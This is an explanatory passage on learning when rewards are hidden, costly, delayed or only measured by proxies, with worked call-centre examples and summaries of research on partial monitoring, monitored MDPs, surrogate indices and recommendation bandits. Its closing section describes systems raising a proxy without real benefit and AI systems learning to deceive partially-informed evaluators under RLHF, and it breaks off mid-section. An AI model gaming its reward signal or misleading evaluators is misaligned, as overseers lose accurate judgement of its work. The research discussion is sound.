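When a company cannot interpret its callers' reactions, it can usually ask some of them how the call went. But asking takes time and annoys people, so the company has to decide which calls to ask about and when to stop asking. The best results it can get depend on which of its actions reveal something about the caller.

### Four classes of problem

Partial monitoring is a model of learning in which the learner never sees its reward directly. In each round the learner picks an action and the world produces an outcome, such as the caller's mood. The action and the outcome together determine a loss (a reward with the sign reversed) and a signal. The learner knows from the start which loss and signal each combination produces, but during a round it sees only the signal. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single action.

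*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) completed a classification of all such problems with finitely many actions and outcomes. Each problem falls into one of four classes, according to how the best possible learner's worst-case regret grows with the number of rounds n. This regret is zero in trivial problems, grows as √n (up to logarithms) in easy ones and as n^(2/3) in hard ones, and is proportional to n in hopeless ones.

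Suppose that continuing a call loses nothing with a calm caller and 1 with a frustrated one, while a transfer loses 0.4 with either. Continuing is better if fewer than 40% of callers are frustrated, but that percentage is unknown. The last three columns show what each action reveals in three versions of the line.

| Action | Loss, calm caller | Loss, frustrated caller | Staff report moods | Only a survey reveals moods | Nothing reveals moods |
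|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 1 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Transfer | 0.4 | 0.4 | Mood | Nothing | Nothing |
| Continue, then survey | 0.3 | 1.3 | Not available | Mood | Not available |
| Class of problem | | | Easy | Hard | Hopeless |

When the staff who take transferred calls report the caller's mood, the line can score each calm caller as −0.4 and each frustrated one as 0.6. The average score estimates how much more continuing loses than transferring. With 30% of callers frustrated, it is 0.7 × (−0.4) + 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.1, so continuing is better by 0.1 per call. Survey answers allow the same calculation. In general, two actions a and b are globally observable if there is a score v such that

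Σ_c v(c, Φ(c, i)) = ℓ(a, i) − ℓ(b, i)

for every outcome i, where c runs over all actions, Φ is the signal and ℓ the loss. They are locally observable if the score needs only actions that are themselves among the best whenever a and b tie for best. Continuing and transferring tie when 40% of callers are frustrated. A transfer is one of the best actions at that point, so staff reports make the pair locally observable. The survey always loses 0.3 more than continuing alone and is never among the best actions, so surveys make the pair only globally observable.

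The difference matters when the two actions are nearly equally good. If one is better by a small gap Δ, the line needs to learn roughly 1/Δ² moods to find out which. Learning a mood from a transfer adds at most Δ to the regret, for a total of about 1/Δ. Learning one from a survey adds 0.3 however small the gap is, for a total of about 0.3/Δ². A line that never investigates may lose Δ on every call, or Δn over n calls. Regret is highest at the gap where investigating and not investigating lose the same amount, and there it is about √n with transfers and n^(2/3) with surveys. Over a million calls, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 with transfers and 10,000 with surveys.

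If nothing reveals moods, no such score exists. When 60% of callers are frustrated, continuing yields 0.2 less reward per call than transferring, and when 20% are, transferring yields 0.2 less than continuing. Any mixture of the two actions yields at least 0.1 less per call than the better action in at least one of these situations, and further calls give no evidence about which situation holds. If transfers carried no penalty, the problem would be trivial, because transferring everyone would be best whatever their moods. A free tone detector with known error rates would also make the problem easy, because the designers could work out the share of frustrated callers from its average output.

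The loss a system takes to get feedback can also change the problem's class. In an example from Lattimore and Szepesvári, a spam filter loses 1 for each wrong label and gets no feedback on its labels. It can also answer "don't know", which loses c and reveals the true label. If c is above 0 and at most ½, this answer is one of the best when spam and genuine mail are equally likely, so the problem is easy. If c is above ½, guessing the more likely label always has a lower expected loss, and the problem is hard.

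Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023) show in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* that a single algorithm, information-directed sampling, comes close to the best worst-case rate in every class. It chooses the mixture of actions with the smallest ratio of squared expected regret to information gained. Suppose the line with surveys may be losing an estimated δ per call by continuing. If it surveys a fraction p of callers and each survey yields information I, the ratio is (δ + 0.3p)² / (pI), which is smallest at p = δ/0.3. The line would therefore survey 20% of callers when δ is 0.06 and 2% when δ has fallen to 0.006.

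### The value of one more look

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that see the reward for a step only if they pay a query cost c. For a bandit, they define the regret over n rounds as the expected value of

Σₜ (μ* − Rₜ + c Qₜ),

where μ* is the mean reward of the best action, Rₜ is the reward earned in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the learner paid to look and 0 if it did not. Rewards count towards the total whether or not the learner sees them. Looking is always worse by c than taking the same action without looking, so these problems belong to the hard class. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give the example of a medical trial in which it costs £5,000 to have doctors evaluate each further patient. After 200 patients the two treatments look almost equal, and the researchers have to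 decide whether to go on.

The earlier calculation of the value of information about a caller's mood covered a single decision. Observing the reward can improve every later call, but often only in combination with other observations. Suppose the line has surveyed 20 callers for each of two opening scripts, and 14 were calm after script A and 12 after script B. If the line started out treating all success rates as equally likely, its estimates are now 15/22 = 68% for A and 13/22 = 59% for B. One more answer cannot put B ahead, because that would take seven calm callers in a row after script B. A greedy rule, which considers only the next answer, would therefore assign that answer zero value and stop the surveys. But B still has about one chance in four of being better, and knowing for certain which script is better would gain about 0.022 calm callers per call. Over 10,000 further calls, that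 is about 220 calm callers, enough to justify more than 700 surveys if each survey is as bad as losing 0.3 calm callers.

A planner could in principle compute the exact value by considering every possible set of answers, but with K actions and n rounds the number of cases grows as n^(2K), which is 10¹⁶ for two scripts and 10,000 calls. The learner also cannot score each action separately and pick the highest, because the right choice between two actions can depend on a third.

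The timing is simpler, because the learner should do all its looking at the start. If it goes one round without looking, it enters the next with the same information and less time to use it, so a look is worth less than before. Krueger and colleagues therefore propose a stopping rule, the mind-changing cost heuristic, under which the learner keeps paying as long as

c m < α × (expected regret of committing now).

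Here m estimates how many looks the second-best action needs to catch up with the best, and α is a tuning factor. For the two scripts, their formula gives m = 8. With α = 1, the line compares a cost of 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 with an expected regret of about 220 and keeps surveying. It would stop if fewer than about 110 calls remained. In simulations the rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it handled both moderate and high query costs better than the others.

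In a task with several steps, the learner must also decide which rewards to pay to see. If every caller hears the same greeting under every policy, the line has no reason to pay to find out how callers react to it. Schulze and Evans handle such choices with tree search, which simulates many possible futures from the learner's current belief. They found that an existing method almost never paid to see rewards. Its simulated learner did not use the rewards it had seen, so paying to see them appeared worthless. The real learner then gained no experience that could have improved the simulations.

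Schulze and Evans's version, BAMCP++, lets the simulated learner learn during each simulation. On 25 random problems with five states, it earned 60.2 on average, against 55.7 for a simple rule that pays for the first N observations of each action's reward. On a ten-state problem that lasted 250 steps, the simple rule earned 42.9 and BAMCP++ earned 32.9. Schulze and Evans explain that the search had far more possible futures to cover in this problem with the same 200,000 simulations per step.

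### Asking for a rating only when unsure

Dialogue systems can use a cruder rule that doesn't require calculating the value of seeing the reward. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained a telephone system that recommends restaurants in Cambridge, learning its reward estimator and its policy at the same time. After each dialogue, a Gaussian process (a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions) estimated the probability that the user would call the dialogue a success. If this probability was between 0.15 and 0.85, the system asked the user. Otherwise, it used the prediction. The range was wider for the first 50 dialogues so that the system asked more often at the start.

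Three training runs with paid users produced 2,550 dialogues. The system asked for a rating after 454 of them, about 150 per run, and skipped the other 2,096, or 82%. Between the 500th and the 850th dialogue, users reported success 90.9% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a system that asked every time and treated every answer as accurate. Su and colleagues attribute the difference to their estimator's allowance for careless ratings.

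For evaluation, the researchers also compared the estimator's predictions with users' verdicts on the 2,096 dialogues for which the system had not requested a rating. Users had judged 204 of these dialogues to be failures. The estimator identified only 52% of the failures, so it rewarded the policy for about 98 failed dialogues as if they had succeeded. Because the estimator was confident in each case, the system never requested the ratings that would have revealed these mistakes. Designers could find such errors by requesting ratings for a small random share of the confident cases, as in the audits described earlier. The rule also ignores the price of a rating and whether the answer could change the policy. In a public service, the system would get ratings only from users who choose to reply.

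### Monitored decision processes

Sometimes the learner cannot see a reward even if it is willing to pay, because a supervisor has gone home or a sensor covers only one room. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, represent this by adding a monitor with its own states, actions and rewards. On the phone line, the monitor's state might be whether a supervisor is on duty, and its action might be a request for the supervisor to listen in. Its reward might be −0.2 for each call that the supervisor hears. At every step the environment generates a reward rᴱ and the monitor a reward rᴹ. In place of rᴱ, the learner receives

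r̂ = f(rᴱ, sᴹ, aᴹ),

where sᴹ and aᴹ are the monitor's state and action. The value of r̂ can be a number or ⊥, the symbol for a missing reward. The learner's goal is still to maximise the discounted sum of rᴱ + rᴹ.

A missing reward does not count as zero, so a household robot gains nothing by damaging the sensors that would record its mistakes. Parisi and colleagues therefore have the learner estimate the reward function from the steps where it saw a reward and use those estimates for the steps where it did not.

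Since the reward counts whether or not it is seen, the best final policy may never pay to see it. Once the line has learned which callers to transfer, having a supervisor listen in adds a cost and changes no decision. During learning, however, a system that avoids this cost may never find the best policy. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) show this in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* by adding a button to the earlier corridor, which has a small coin nearby and a large coin further away. The learner can see what the coins are worth only after pushing the button, which has a cost. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button.

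Many exploration methods rely on the same optimism that kept the learner at the small coin before, and the button does not help them. Suppose the learner assumes that each coin is worth 1. The small coin is one step away, the large one is five steps away, each step of delay reduces a reward by 1%, and pressing the button gives a reward of −0.2. The learner values the small coin at 1, the large coin at 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96, and the large coin with the button at no more than 0.76. It takes the small coin and receives ⊥, so its estimates don't change.

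An optimistic learner plans as if its hopeful guesses about the rewards were known facts, and the best plan never includes paying to see rewards that are already known, so it never looks. Schulze and Evans point out that Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible world at random and plans as if it were the real one, fails for the same reason. Q-learning also fails, because an action's value is always lower with a paid look than without one and the learner stops looking.

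### Exploring without relying on the reward

Parisi and colleagues solve this by counting how often the learner has tried each action in each state, including the monitor's states and actions. At step t, the learner finds the combination it has tried least and calls that count N. If (log t) / N is above a threshold β, it heads for that combination. Otherwise, it takes the action that currently looks best. With a threshold of 1, it must have tried every combination at least 7 times by step 1,000 to stop exploring, but only 14 times by step 1,000,000.

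To find its way, the learner trains a separate value function for each combination, using an artificial reward of 1 for reaching it. This reward is always visible, so the learner can get to the button whatever it believes about the coins. The expected share of its time spent exploring is less than

(|S| |A| D / t) × (log t / β + 1),

where |S| |A| is the number of combinations and D limits the average number of steps needed to reach any of them. With 20 combinations, D = 10 and β = 1, the limit is 20% after 10,000 steps and 0.3% after a million. The learner's estimates converge to the right values as long as every reward is visible under some circumstances.

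The tests used small grid worlds and five kinds of monitor. The simplest monitor hid positive and negative rewards at random half of the time, and the most demanding showed rewards only after a correct sequence of penalized actions. Only the counting method found the best policy in the vast majority of the 100 runs for every world and monitor. Optimism worked best when the world was predictable and every reward was visible, but it failed even when rewards were just hidden at random.

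### When some rewards can never be seen

Counting spreads the learner's effort evenly, including over rewards that it has already seen many times or can never see. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* presents a more selective algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB. It builds on an optimistic method that raises the estimated reward of anything the learner has tried N times by a bonus proportional to 1/√N. Monitored MBIE-EB uses separate bonuses for the environment's rewards, the monitor's rewards and the transitions. The count for an environment reward goes up only when the learner sees that reward.

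With this change alone, the bonus for a permanently hidden reward would never shrink, and the learner would pursue it forever. The algorithm therefore assigns the lowest possible value to any reward it has never observed. In the paper's example, one path leads to a snake, another to gold bars, and a third to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the learner can never observe which. Because the algorithm gives the third path the lowest value, the learner takes the gold bars even if the chest is there.

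Such caution can lose a lot of reward. Suppose the phone line could never observe how callers from withheld numbers feel after it continues. It would plan for the worst case and transfer them all. With the rewards from the first example, that loses 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on every such caller who is calm.

Pessimism would also discourage the learner from seeking out rewards that are merely hard to see. The algorithm therefore devotes some episodes entirely to trying to observe rewards it has never seen. After n failed attempts, it puts the highest plausible chance of success at 1 − e^(−b/n), where b sets how persistent it is. With b at 3, this is 95% after one failure, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred, so the learner gradually gives up.

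The number of steps on which the algorithm falls more than ε short of the best worst-case policy is, with high probability and leaving out logarithms, at most of order

|S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ),

where H is the maximum length of an episode and ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If 5% of callers answer a survey instead of 10%, the bound doubles. The paper proves, for the simpler case of a bandit, that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable. The bound is too loose for practical planning, since with γ at 0.99 the term (1 − γ)⁵ alone multiplies it by ten billion, and the researchers tuned the algorithm by hand for their tests.

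Monitored MBIE-EB did better than the counting method on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the other five. In a further task, some cells carried a penalty of 10 that the learner could never see, and a button made the other rewards visible only 5% of the time. Monitored MBIE-EB learned to avoid those cells and reach the goal. The counting method kept entering them because nothing corrected its random first guess about their value. The researchers note that it would eventually have learned to avoid them if its first guesses had been pessimistic. When they gave Monitored MBIE-EB a correct model of the monitor, it needed 30% fewer steps. The task favours pessimism, however, because the hidden rewards were the worst possible, and the algorithm would also have avoided the cells if they had held high rewards.

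### Generalising from visible rewards

Worst-case choice treats a hidden reward as unrelated to the visible ones, although callers who can't be surveyed probably have something in common with those who can. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) use such similarities in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* by training a neural network to predict rewards. Their simulated robot waters plants on a 10-by-10 grid. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. There are more than 10¹⁸ possible situations, far too many for a method that counts visits to each one.

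In the first test, the robot could pay 0.2 to see the reward for a step. With the reward network, it learned to water correctly and soon stopped paying. A version that replaced ⊥ with zero kept paying at every step, because its unmonitored watering appeared to earn nothing. Another version, which discarded all steps without a visible reward, paid every time it watered a plant.

In the next test, rewards were visible only in the left half of the room, and the robot had no way to reveal those in the right half. Strictly speaking, this problem has no solution, because no observation can rule out the possibility that the plants on the right should stay dry. Yet the robot did almost equally well in both halves, because the network generalized from the plants on the left to those on the right.

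The same assumption failed when the researchers added cacti to the unmonitored half only. The robot lost a point whenever it watered a cactus, but it watered them about as often as the other plants, even though they looked different to it. A phone line would run the same risk if callers who never answer surveys disliked a script that other callers enjoy.

To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. The networks' reward estimates are similar for familiar plants but can differ for new ones. The method repeatedly draws ten networks and improves the policy according to the one that rates it lowest. For the kinds of unfamiliar plant that the robot had previously watered, this cut watering to 19–41% of the earlier rate, while familiar plants in the unmonitored half were watered 16% more often. The researchers counted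 waterings, not rewards, so the test shows that the robot became more cautious but not that it made better decisions about the new plants.

### The assumption of a truthful monitor

The guarantees for monitored decision processes assume that the monitor shows either the true reward or ⊥. The original framework allows a monitor to show a wrong number, but neither the convergence proof for the counting method nor the bound for Monitored MBIE-EB covers that case. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) keep the assumption in the published version of their study. (All these papers call r̂ a "proxy reward", but a truthful monitor never shows a proxy in the sense used here.)

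Neither a tone detector nor a survey that some callers answer out of politeness meets this condition. In the earlier example, script B made frustration harder to hear. A learner that paid for the detector's reports and treated them as true rewards would become certain that script B was better, when it was actually worse. It would then stop checking the rewards, so nothing could correct the mistake.

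Correcting the reports with each script's own error rates removes the bias, but the line then needs about 1,840 reports per script to tell the two scripts apart, compared with about 350 truthful answers. It is therefore better to buy truthful answers unless each one costs more than about five times as much as a detector report.

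## Using early signals for rewards that arrive late

Some rewards are delayed rather than unobserved. Within a few days a company can usually tell whether a caller had to ring back about the same problem, and in six months it will know whether the caller is still a customer. A learner could wait for the later reward, but even with a 60-day delay, a phone line that takes 1,000 calls a day will handle 60,000 calls before the first reward arrives. The learner could instead learn within days from an early surrogate outcome, such as whether the caller rings back, at the risk of learning the wrong thing.

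### Callbacks in a call centre

Call centres have traditionally judged themselves by waiting times and call lengths, which they know as soon as a call ends. De Véricourt and Zhou argued in *Managing Response Time in a Call-Routing Problem with Service Failure* (2005) that these measures do not show whether the call solved the customer's problem. At the European telecoms company that prompted their work, customers spoke to more than three people on average before one solved their problem. De Véricourt and Zhou therefore measured quality by the probability p that a call resolves the problem, so that the customer does not call back.

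An agent who finishes μ calls an hour and resolves the problem in a fraction p of them resolves pμ problems an hour. Suppose agent A takes 4 minutes per call and resolves 40% of problems, while agent B takes 6 minutes and resolves 75%. A finishes 15 calls an hour and resolves 6 problems, while B finishes 10 and resolves 7.5. A system rewarded for short calls would rank A above B, even though A spends 10 minutes on calls per resolved problem and B spends 8.

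De Véricourt and Zhou prove that the centre should send a call to the group of agents with the highest pμ whenever one of them is free, if it wants to minimise the total time customers spend, including callbacks. They also evaluated the simple rule of always using the free agent with the highest pμ. In 54 cases with two groups of agents, customers' total time under this rule was at most about 14% longer than under the best policy, and usually less than 3% longer. Assigning calls at random made it up to 161% longer.

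A delay before the callback hardly affects this rule. Even when dissatisfied customers waited more than five hours on average to call back, the total time stayed within 1% of the theoretical minimum, because the delay changes when callbacks arrive but not how many there are. However, the rule assumes that the centre already knows p for every agent. A system that has to learn p must decide what to make of recent calls. Suppose an agent usually resolves 60% of problems, and the other customers call back after an average of five hours, with exponentially distributed delays. If a customer has not called back after five hours, the probability that the call resolved the problem is

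0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4e⁻¹) = 0.80,

and after a day it is 0.99. The system can use these probabilities straight away instead of ignoring the call until the outcome is certain.

The model also assumes that every dissatisfied customer calls back, although de Véricourt and Zhou acknowledge that some would leave the company instead. Suppose agent C resolves 60% of problems and half of the remaining customers leave, so only 20% of C's customers call back. Agent D resolves 70% and the other 30% call back. C looks better than D because more of C's customers leave with their problems unresolved. Waiting longer for callbacks would not correct this, but checking later whether customers renewed their contracts might.

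### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, estimate an action's effect on a late reward by combining two sets of records. The old records contain early outcomes S and the late reward Y, but need not show which action each person received. The new records come from an experiment and contain the actions and early outcomes, but not the late rewards. From the old records, the researchers fit

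μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

where X is what they knew about each person beforehand. This prediction is the surrogate index. They then compute it for everyone in the experiment and compare its average between the groups that received different actions.

Suppose that, in a company's old records, 90% of callers who did not ring back within a week were still customers six months later, compared with 70% of those who did. A new closing script raises the share who do not ring back from 60% to 80%. Predicted six-month retention rises from 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82% to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%, so the company can estimate a gain of 4 percentage points without waiting six months.

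The prediction is right on average under three conditions:

- Unconfoundedness: the experiment assigns actions at random, or at least independently of people's potential outcomes, given X.
- Surrogacy: among people with the same S and X, the action gives no further information about Y. Above all, the action must affect the late reward only through the early outcomes.
- Comparability: people with the same S and X have the same distribution of late rewards in both sets of records.

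The two sets of records cannot show whether surrogacy holds, because neither contains both the action and the late reward. Athey and colleagues recommend using several early outcomes, since together they are more likely to capture all the ways the action affects the late reward. For example, clicks on informative advertisements may predict purchases well, but a clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error in predicting purchases.

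### The surrogate paradox

Now suppose the new closing script reduces callbacks by warning callers that they will have to queue for 40 minutes if they ring again. Six months later, the company finds the following:

| | Old script: still customers | New script: still customers |
|---|---|---|
| Did not ring back | 540 of 600 (90%) | 640 of 800 (80%) |
| Rang back | 280 of 400 (70%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
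| All callers | 820 of 1,000 (82%) | 760 of 1,000 (76%) |

The new script improves the early signal by reducing callbacks, and under both scripts callers who do not ring back are more likely to stay. The index therefore predicted a 4-point gain in retention, but the script lowers it by 6 points. Among callers with the same early outcome, retention is 10 points lower with the new script, a loss that the number of callbacks does not capture.

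Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), Chen, Geng and Jia worked out in 2007 when it can occur, and VanderWeele showed in 2013 that a positive association between the early and late outcomes is not generally enough to prevent it. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule it out. A better early signal must go with a better late reward whichever action people receive, the action must not make the early signal worse, and the action must not make the late reward worse among people with the same early signal. The script violates only the last condition, which is the hardest to check because checking it requires data on late rewards under the new action.

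Designers who cannot check the condition can assume a limit on how badly it fails, as with the confounded call log. The predicted gain of 4 points is safe only if the script changes retention by less than 4 points among callers with the same early outcome.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that the paradox can also occur when an action works entirely through the early signal, if something hidden affects both the signal and the late reward. Suppose subscribers to a music service who have plenty of free time listen for three hours a day and 88% of them renew, while busy subscribers listen for one hour and 70% renew. In the records, each extra hour of listening is associated with a renewal rate 9 points higher. But suppose free time explains the whole difference, and the extra hour itself tires people slightly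 and lowers renewals by 1 point. If the service adds an autoplay feature that makes everyone listen for an hour longer, the index will predict a gain of 9 points when the true effect is a loss of 1. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) addresses this problem by adapting the method described earlier for call logs, which uses two proxies for a hidden cause.

### Testing the index against known results

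Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme in California whose long-term results were already known. In a randomised trial of about 5,400 welfare recipients in Riverside, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers set this result aside and fitted an index to 13,725 people at three other sites, ignoring who had received the training.

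The index estimated the effect in Riverside at 6.1 points, using six quarters of employment, earnings and benefit records. The effect on employment during those six quarters was 11.7 points, almost twice the long-term figure, because the gains faded. With only one quarter of records, the index gave an estimate of 1.1 points, which is far too low.

The result depends heavily on the surrogacy assumption. Without it, the same six quarters of data are compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. A direct test found no sign that surrogacy failed at six quarters, but comparability failed by about one point. Nobody running a new programme could have known in advance that six quarters would be enough. The researchers propose a library of indices that have matched long-term results, so that later studies can reuse them.

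*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) made the same kind of comparison for nine long-running randomised trials in development economics and found that surrogate estimates tended to be too low. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used an index both to choose actions and to measure their effects. After the first month, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. A policy trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

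### Impatient bandits

A learner in continuous use can update its prediction of each reward daily, as more of that reward becomes visible. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) applies this to podcast recommendations at Spotify. The reward for recommending a show is the number of days the listener plays it in the 60 days after discovering it. A system that waits for complete rewards cannot learn whether listeners keep returning to a new show until the show is two months old.

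For each show a, the method keeps a belief about θₐ, a list of 60 numbers giving the average share of listeners who play the show on each day after discovery. The model is

θₐ ~ N(m, Σ), Yᵤ ~ N(θₐ, V),

where N is a normal distribution and Yᵤ is one listener's 60-day record. Older shows supply the other quantities: m is their average pattern, Σ describes how the pattern varies between shows, and V describes how listeners to the same show differ.

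Every day, a Bayesian filter uses the newly visible part of each listener's record to update the belief about all 60 numbers. If older shows that were popular on day 5 were usually popular on day 50 too, high popularity on day 5 raises the estimate for day 50. The filter also uses V to account for correlations within one listener's record, so it does not treat ten visits by the same keen listener as ten independent pieces of evidence.

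Suppose shows average 10 days of listening with a standard deviation of 4, and a show's early popularity has a correlation of 0.8 with its final reward. A new show that many people have tried has an early popularity one standard deviation above average. Its expected reward is then 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 13.2 days, and the standard deviation falls to 4 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 2.4. An algorithm that treated early popularity as the reward would leave out this remaining uncertainty. If the show later loses its audience, the filter lowers its estimate as data from later days arrive, so the method does not need the early signal to satisfy surrogacy.

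The algorithm chooses recommendations by Thompson sampling. For each listener, it draws one θₐ for every show from the current beliefs, adds up the 60 numbers in each θₐ and recommends the show with the highest total. An untested show, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, would beat the promising show in about a quarter of draws, so it would still get some listeners. Thompson sampling failed when a learner had to accept a penalty to see rewards, but here the rewards arrive without one.

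Zhang and colleagues prove that, apart from a small rounding error, the expected regret per listener on day t is at most

e^(−G(t)) × σ √(2K log K / (σ²/τ² + n)).

Here K is the number of shows, n is the number of past recommendations with complete rewards, σ is the standard deviation of rewards across listeners to the same show, and τ is the standard deviation of average rewards across shows. G(t), the value of progressive feedback, measures how much the incomplete records can reduce uncertainty about a show's average reward. If they reduce that uncertainty from a standard deviation of 4 to 2.4, as in the example, e^(−G) is 0.6, and the bound is 40% lower than for a learner that waits for complete rewards.

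The researchers compared the impatient bandit with other algorithms in simulations that replayed real listening records for 200 shows. One alternative waited for complete rewards, and another learned only from whether listeners returned the day after discovering a show. These two did about equally badly for the first 60 days. The one that waited then improved, while the other kept losing reward at a steady rate. The impatient bandit did only slightly worse than an algorithm that received all 60 days of data without delay. In a harder test, a new show replaced an old one every day. Waiting was no better than using the next-day signal, and the impatient bandit had less than half the regret of either. However, it did no better than waiting when the researchers replaced what it had learned from older shows with an uninformative starting belief.

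Spotify also ran a two-month test, involving hundreds of millions of users, that compared the new method with a system that waited for complete rewards. For recently released shows, the new method increased days of listening per recommendation displayed by more than 50%. Across all shows the increase was 7%, although listeners discovered slightly fewer shows. The test did not compare the method with a system that used a short-term signal. The live version ranked shows by expected reward and did no deliberate exploration, so the test is strong evidence for the filter, but the evidence for Thompson sampling comes from the simulations.

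### How well early metrics predict late ones

Online platforms run thousands of experiments a year, mostly too short to show long-term effects. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked how often Netflix would have made the same decision after 14 days as after 63. They predicted each user's 63-day average on a metric from the same metric over the first 14 days. The decisions agreed about 95% of the time, and no change supported by the predictions turned out to be significantly harmful.

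The 95% agreement overstates how well the early prediction works, because few changes were worth launching. The prediction identified 65% of the changes that the 63-day results supported, and those results supported 79% of the changes it favoured. Together, these figures imply that only about one change in ten was worth launching, so never launching anything would have agreed with the 63-day results about 90% of the time. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, which makes agreement more likely. The researchers argue that shorter tests are still worthwhile, because Netflix would need only about 53% more of them to make up for the missed improvements and could run up to four times as many.

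*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs, and that a metric's short-term value is often hard to beat as a predictor of its long-term value. The exceptions were mostly changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing experiments. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but was above a comparison group's after three months. Facebook removed several quality measures, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, whose activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. A learner rewarded for the first month's activity would have removed the measures for everyone.

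Reversals may be more common than the experts' experience suggests. Sigerson and colleagues note that there is little systematic public evidence and that platforms usually stop tests early when the effects are very large, so the tests that run for months are not typical.

An effect can also change greatly in size without reversing. Goli and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of more advertising on Pandora, an internet radio service, could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Estimates based on ordinary usage records instead of the randomised experiment were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. The workshop's participants therefore preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments, although few platforms have run enough long ones.

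A company can check its early metrics against the late reward with even a few long experiments. When an experiment measures both, *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) recommends basing the decision on a weighted average of the two estimated effects. The early metric should get more weight when it tracks the late reward more closely, and less when the experiment is large enough to measure the late reward precisely.

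A metric that has passed such checks can still fail as a predictor once people try to raise it. One workshop participant described a team that finds a link between users' activity after 7 days and after 60 days, and then sends everyone a notification every seventh day. The notifications raise activity on day 7, but that activity no longer predicts activity on day 60.

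## What happens when a system is trained to raise its proxy

The 7-day activity figure in the last example predicted well until a team acted on it. Designers check a proxy against the true reward using records of past behaviour. Training then moves the policy towards whatever scores highest on the proxy, including behaviour that those records contain few examples of. A policy can raise the proxy without serving people better by selecting cases where the proxy already errs, changing how people express themselves, or changing the people.

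### Three routes on the phone line

Selection can raise the proxy more than the true outcome even if no caller behaves differently. Suppose the designers test 100 opening scripts, and the share of callers who end the turn calm varies between scripts with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The tone detector's score for each script also contains an error with a standard deviation of 4 points, unrelated to how good the script is. The script with the highest score will be about 12.5 points above average on the detector, but only about 4.5 points above average in calm callers. The other 8 points are error, because choosing the highest score favors scripts that the detector overrates. With five scripts, the error would be under 4 points.

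A script can also discourage complaint without easing frustration. Suppose the line starts warning callers that it records calls and hangs up on anyone who is rude. As many callers are frustrated as before, but more of them keep their voices level, so the detector catches 40% of frustrated callers instead of 80%.

Finally, the line can change who calls. Suppose it makes people who sounded frustrated last month wait longer this month, and half of them stop calling. The table shows what happens to 1,000 callers, 300 of whom were originally frustrated. The last column applies the earlier correction with the detector's original error rates.

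| | Calls | Callers who end calm | Detector silent | Corrected proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original script | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 690 (69%) | 70% |
| Warning about rudeness | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 810 (81%) | 87% |
| Half of frustrated callers stop calling | 850 | 700 (82%) | 660 (78%) | 82% |

The correction makes the false gain from the warning larger, as it did for the script that made frustration harder to hear, but a new audit of the detector would reveal the problem. An audit would find nothing wrong when callers leave, because the detector is still as accurate as before. The average reward per call does rise, but the designers' reward never counted the people who gave up. Callers who stay can also change. Someone who has been refused five times may take the sixth refusal calmly because they no longer expect help.

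### Evaluators who see only part of the work

On the phone line, the system lacks information about the person. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the reverse case, in which a person judges a system's work but sees only part of what the system did.

Their evaluator compares pairs of records, and the system learns a reward function from the choices, as in the Bradley–Terry fit described earlier. A record o shows only part of the sequence of states s behind it. The evaluator therefore forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened, and tends to prefer the record with the higher expected total reward. Ordinary RLHF ignores this step and treats the choices as judgements of s itself. Let G(s) be the true total reward, and suppose that each sequence always produces the same record O(s). With unlimited comparisons, the learner then arrives at

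G_obs(s) = Σₓ B(x | O(s)) G(x),

where x runs over all possible sequences. This is how good s looks to the evaluator. Training raises J_obs, the policy's average of G_obs, instead of J, its average of G. Lang and colleagues define two errors,

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)),

for how far the evaluator overestimates or underestimates the sequence. They then name two kinds of failure, each measured against a reference policy:

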